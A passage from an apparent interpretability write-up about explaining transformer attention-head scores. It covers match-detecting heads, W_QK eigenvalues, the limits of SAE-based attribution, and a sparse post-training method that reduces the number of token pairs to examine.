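These prompts cover only two of the four cases in a full comparison. Heads that preferred yellow whatever the fruit would give the same result, so the test also needs a fruit that is normally red, such as a strawberry. But two other findings make a simple colour preference unlikely. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", and the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tended to be positive in the first group of heads and negative in the second. With positive eigenvalues, similar vectors at the two positions raise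 the score, as we would expect of a head that detects a match.

The method explains a head's scores but not the resulting shares of attention, because each share also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Another limitation comes from using SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, which Kamath and colleagues did to keep track of individual heads. With this setup, effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so the edges that represent them may be accurate only near the original prompt.

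The number of pairs is also a problem. With 100 active features at each position, every head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the number of token pairs by training a model further so that most of its attention is set to zero. The resulting model needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than GPT-2 to account for 90% of the total attribution. But the extra training changes the weights, so an interaction found in the sparse model still has to be tested in the original.
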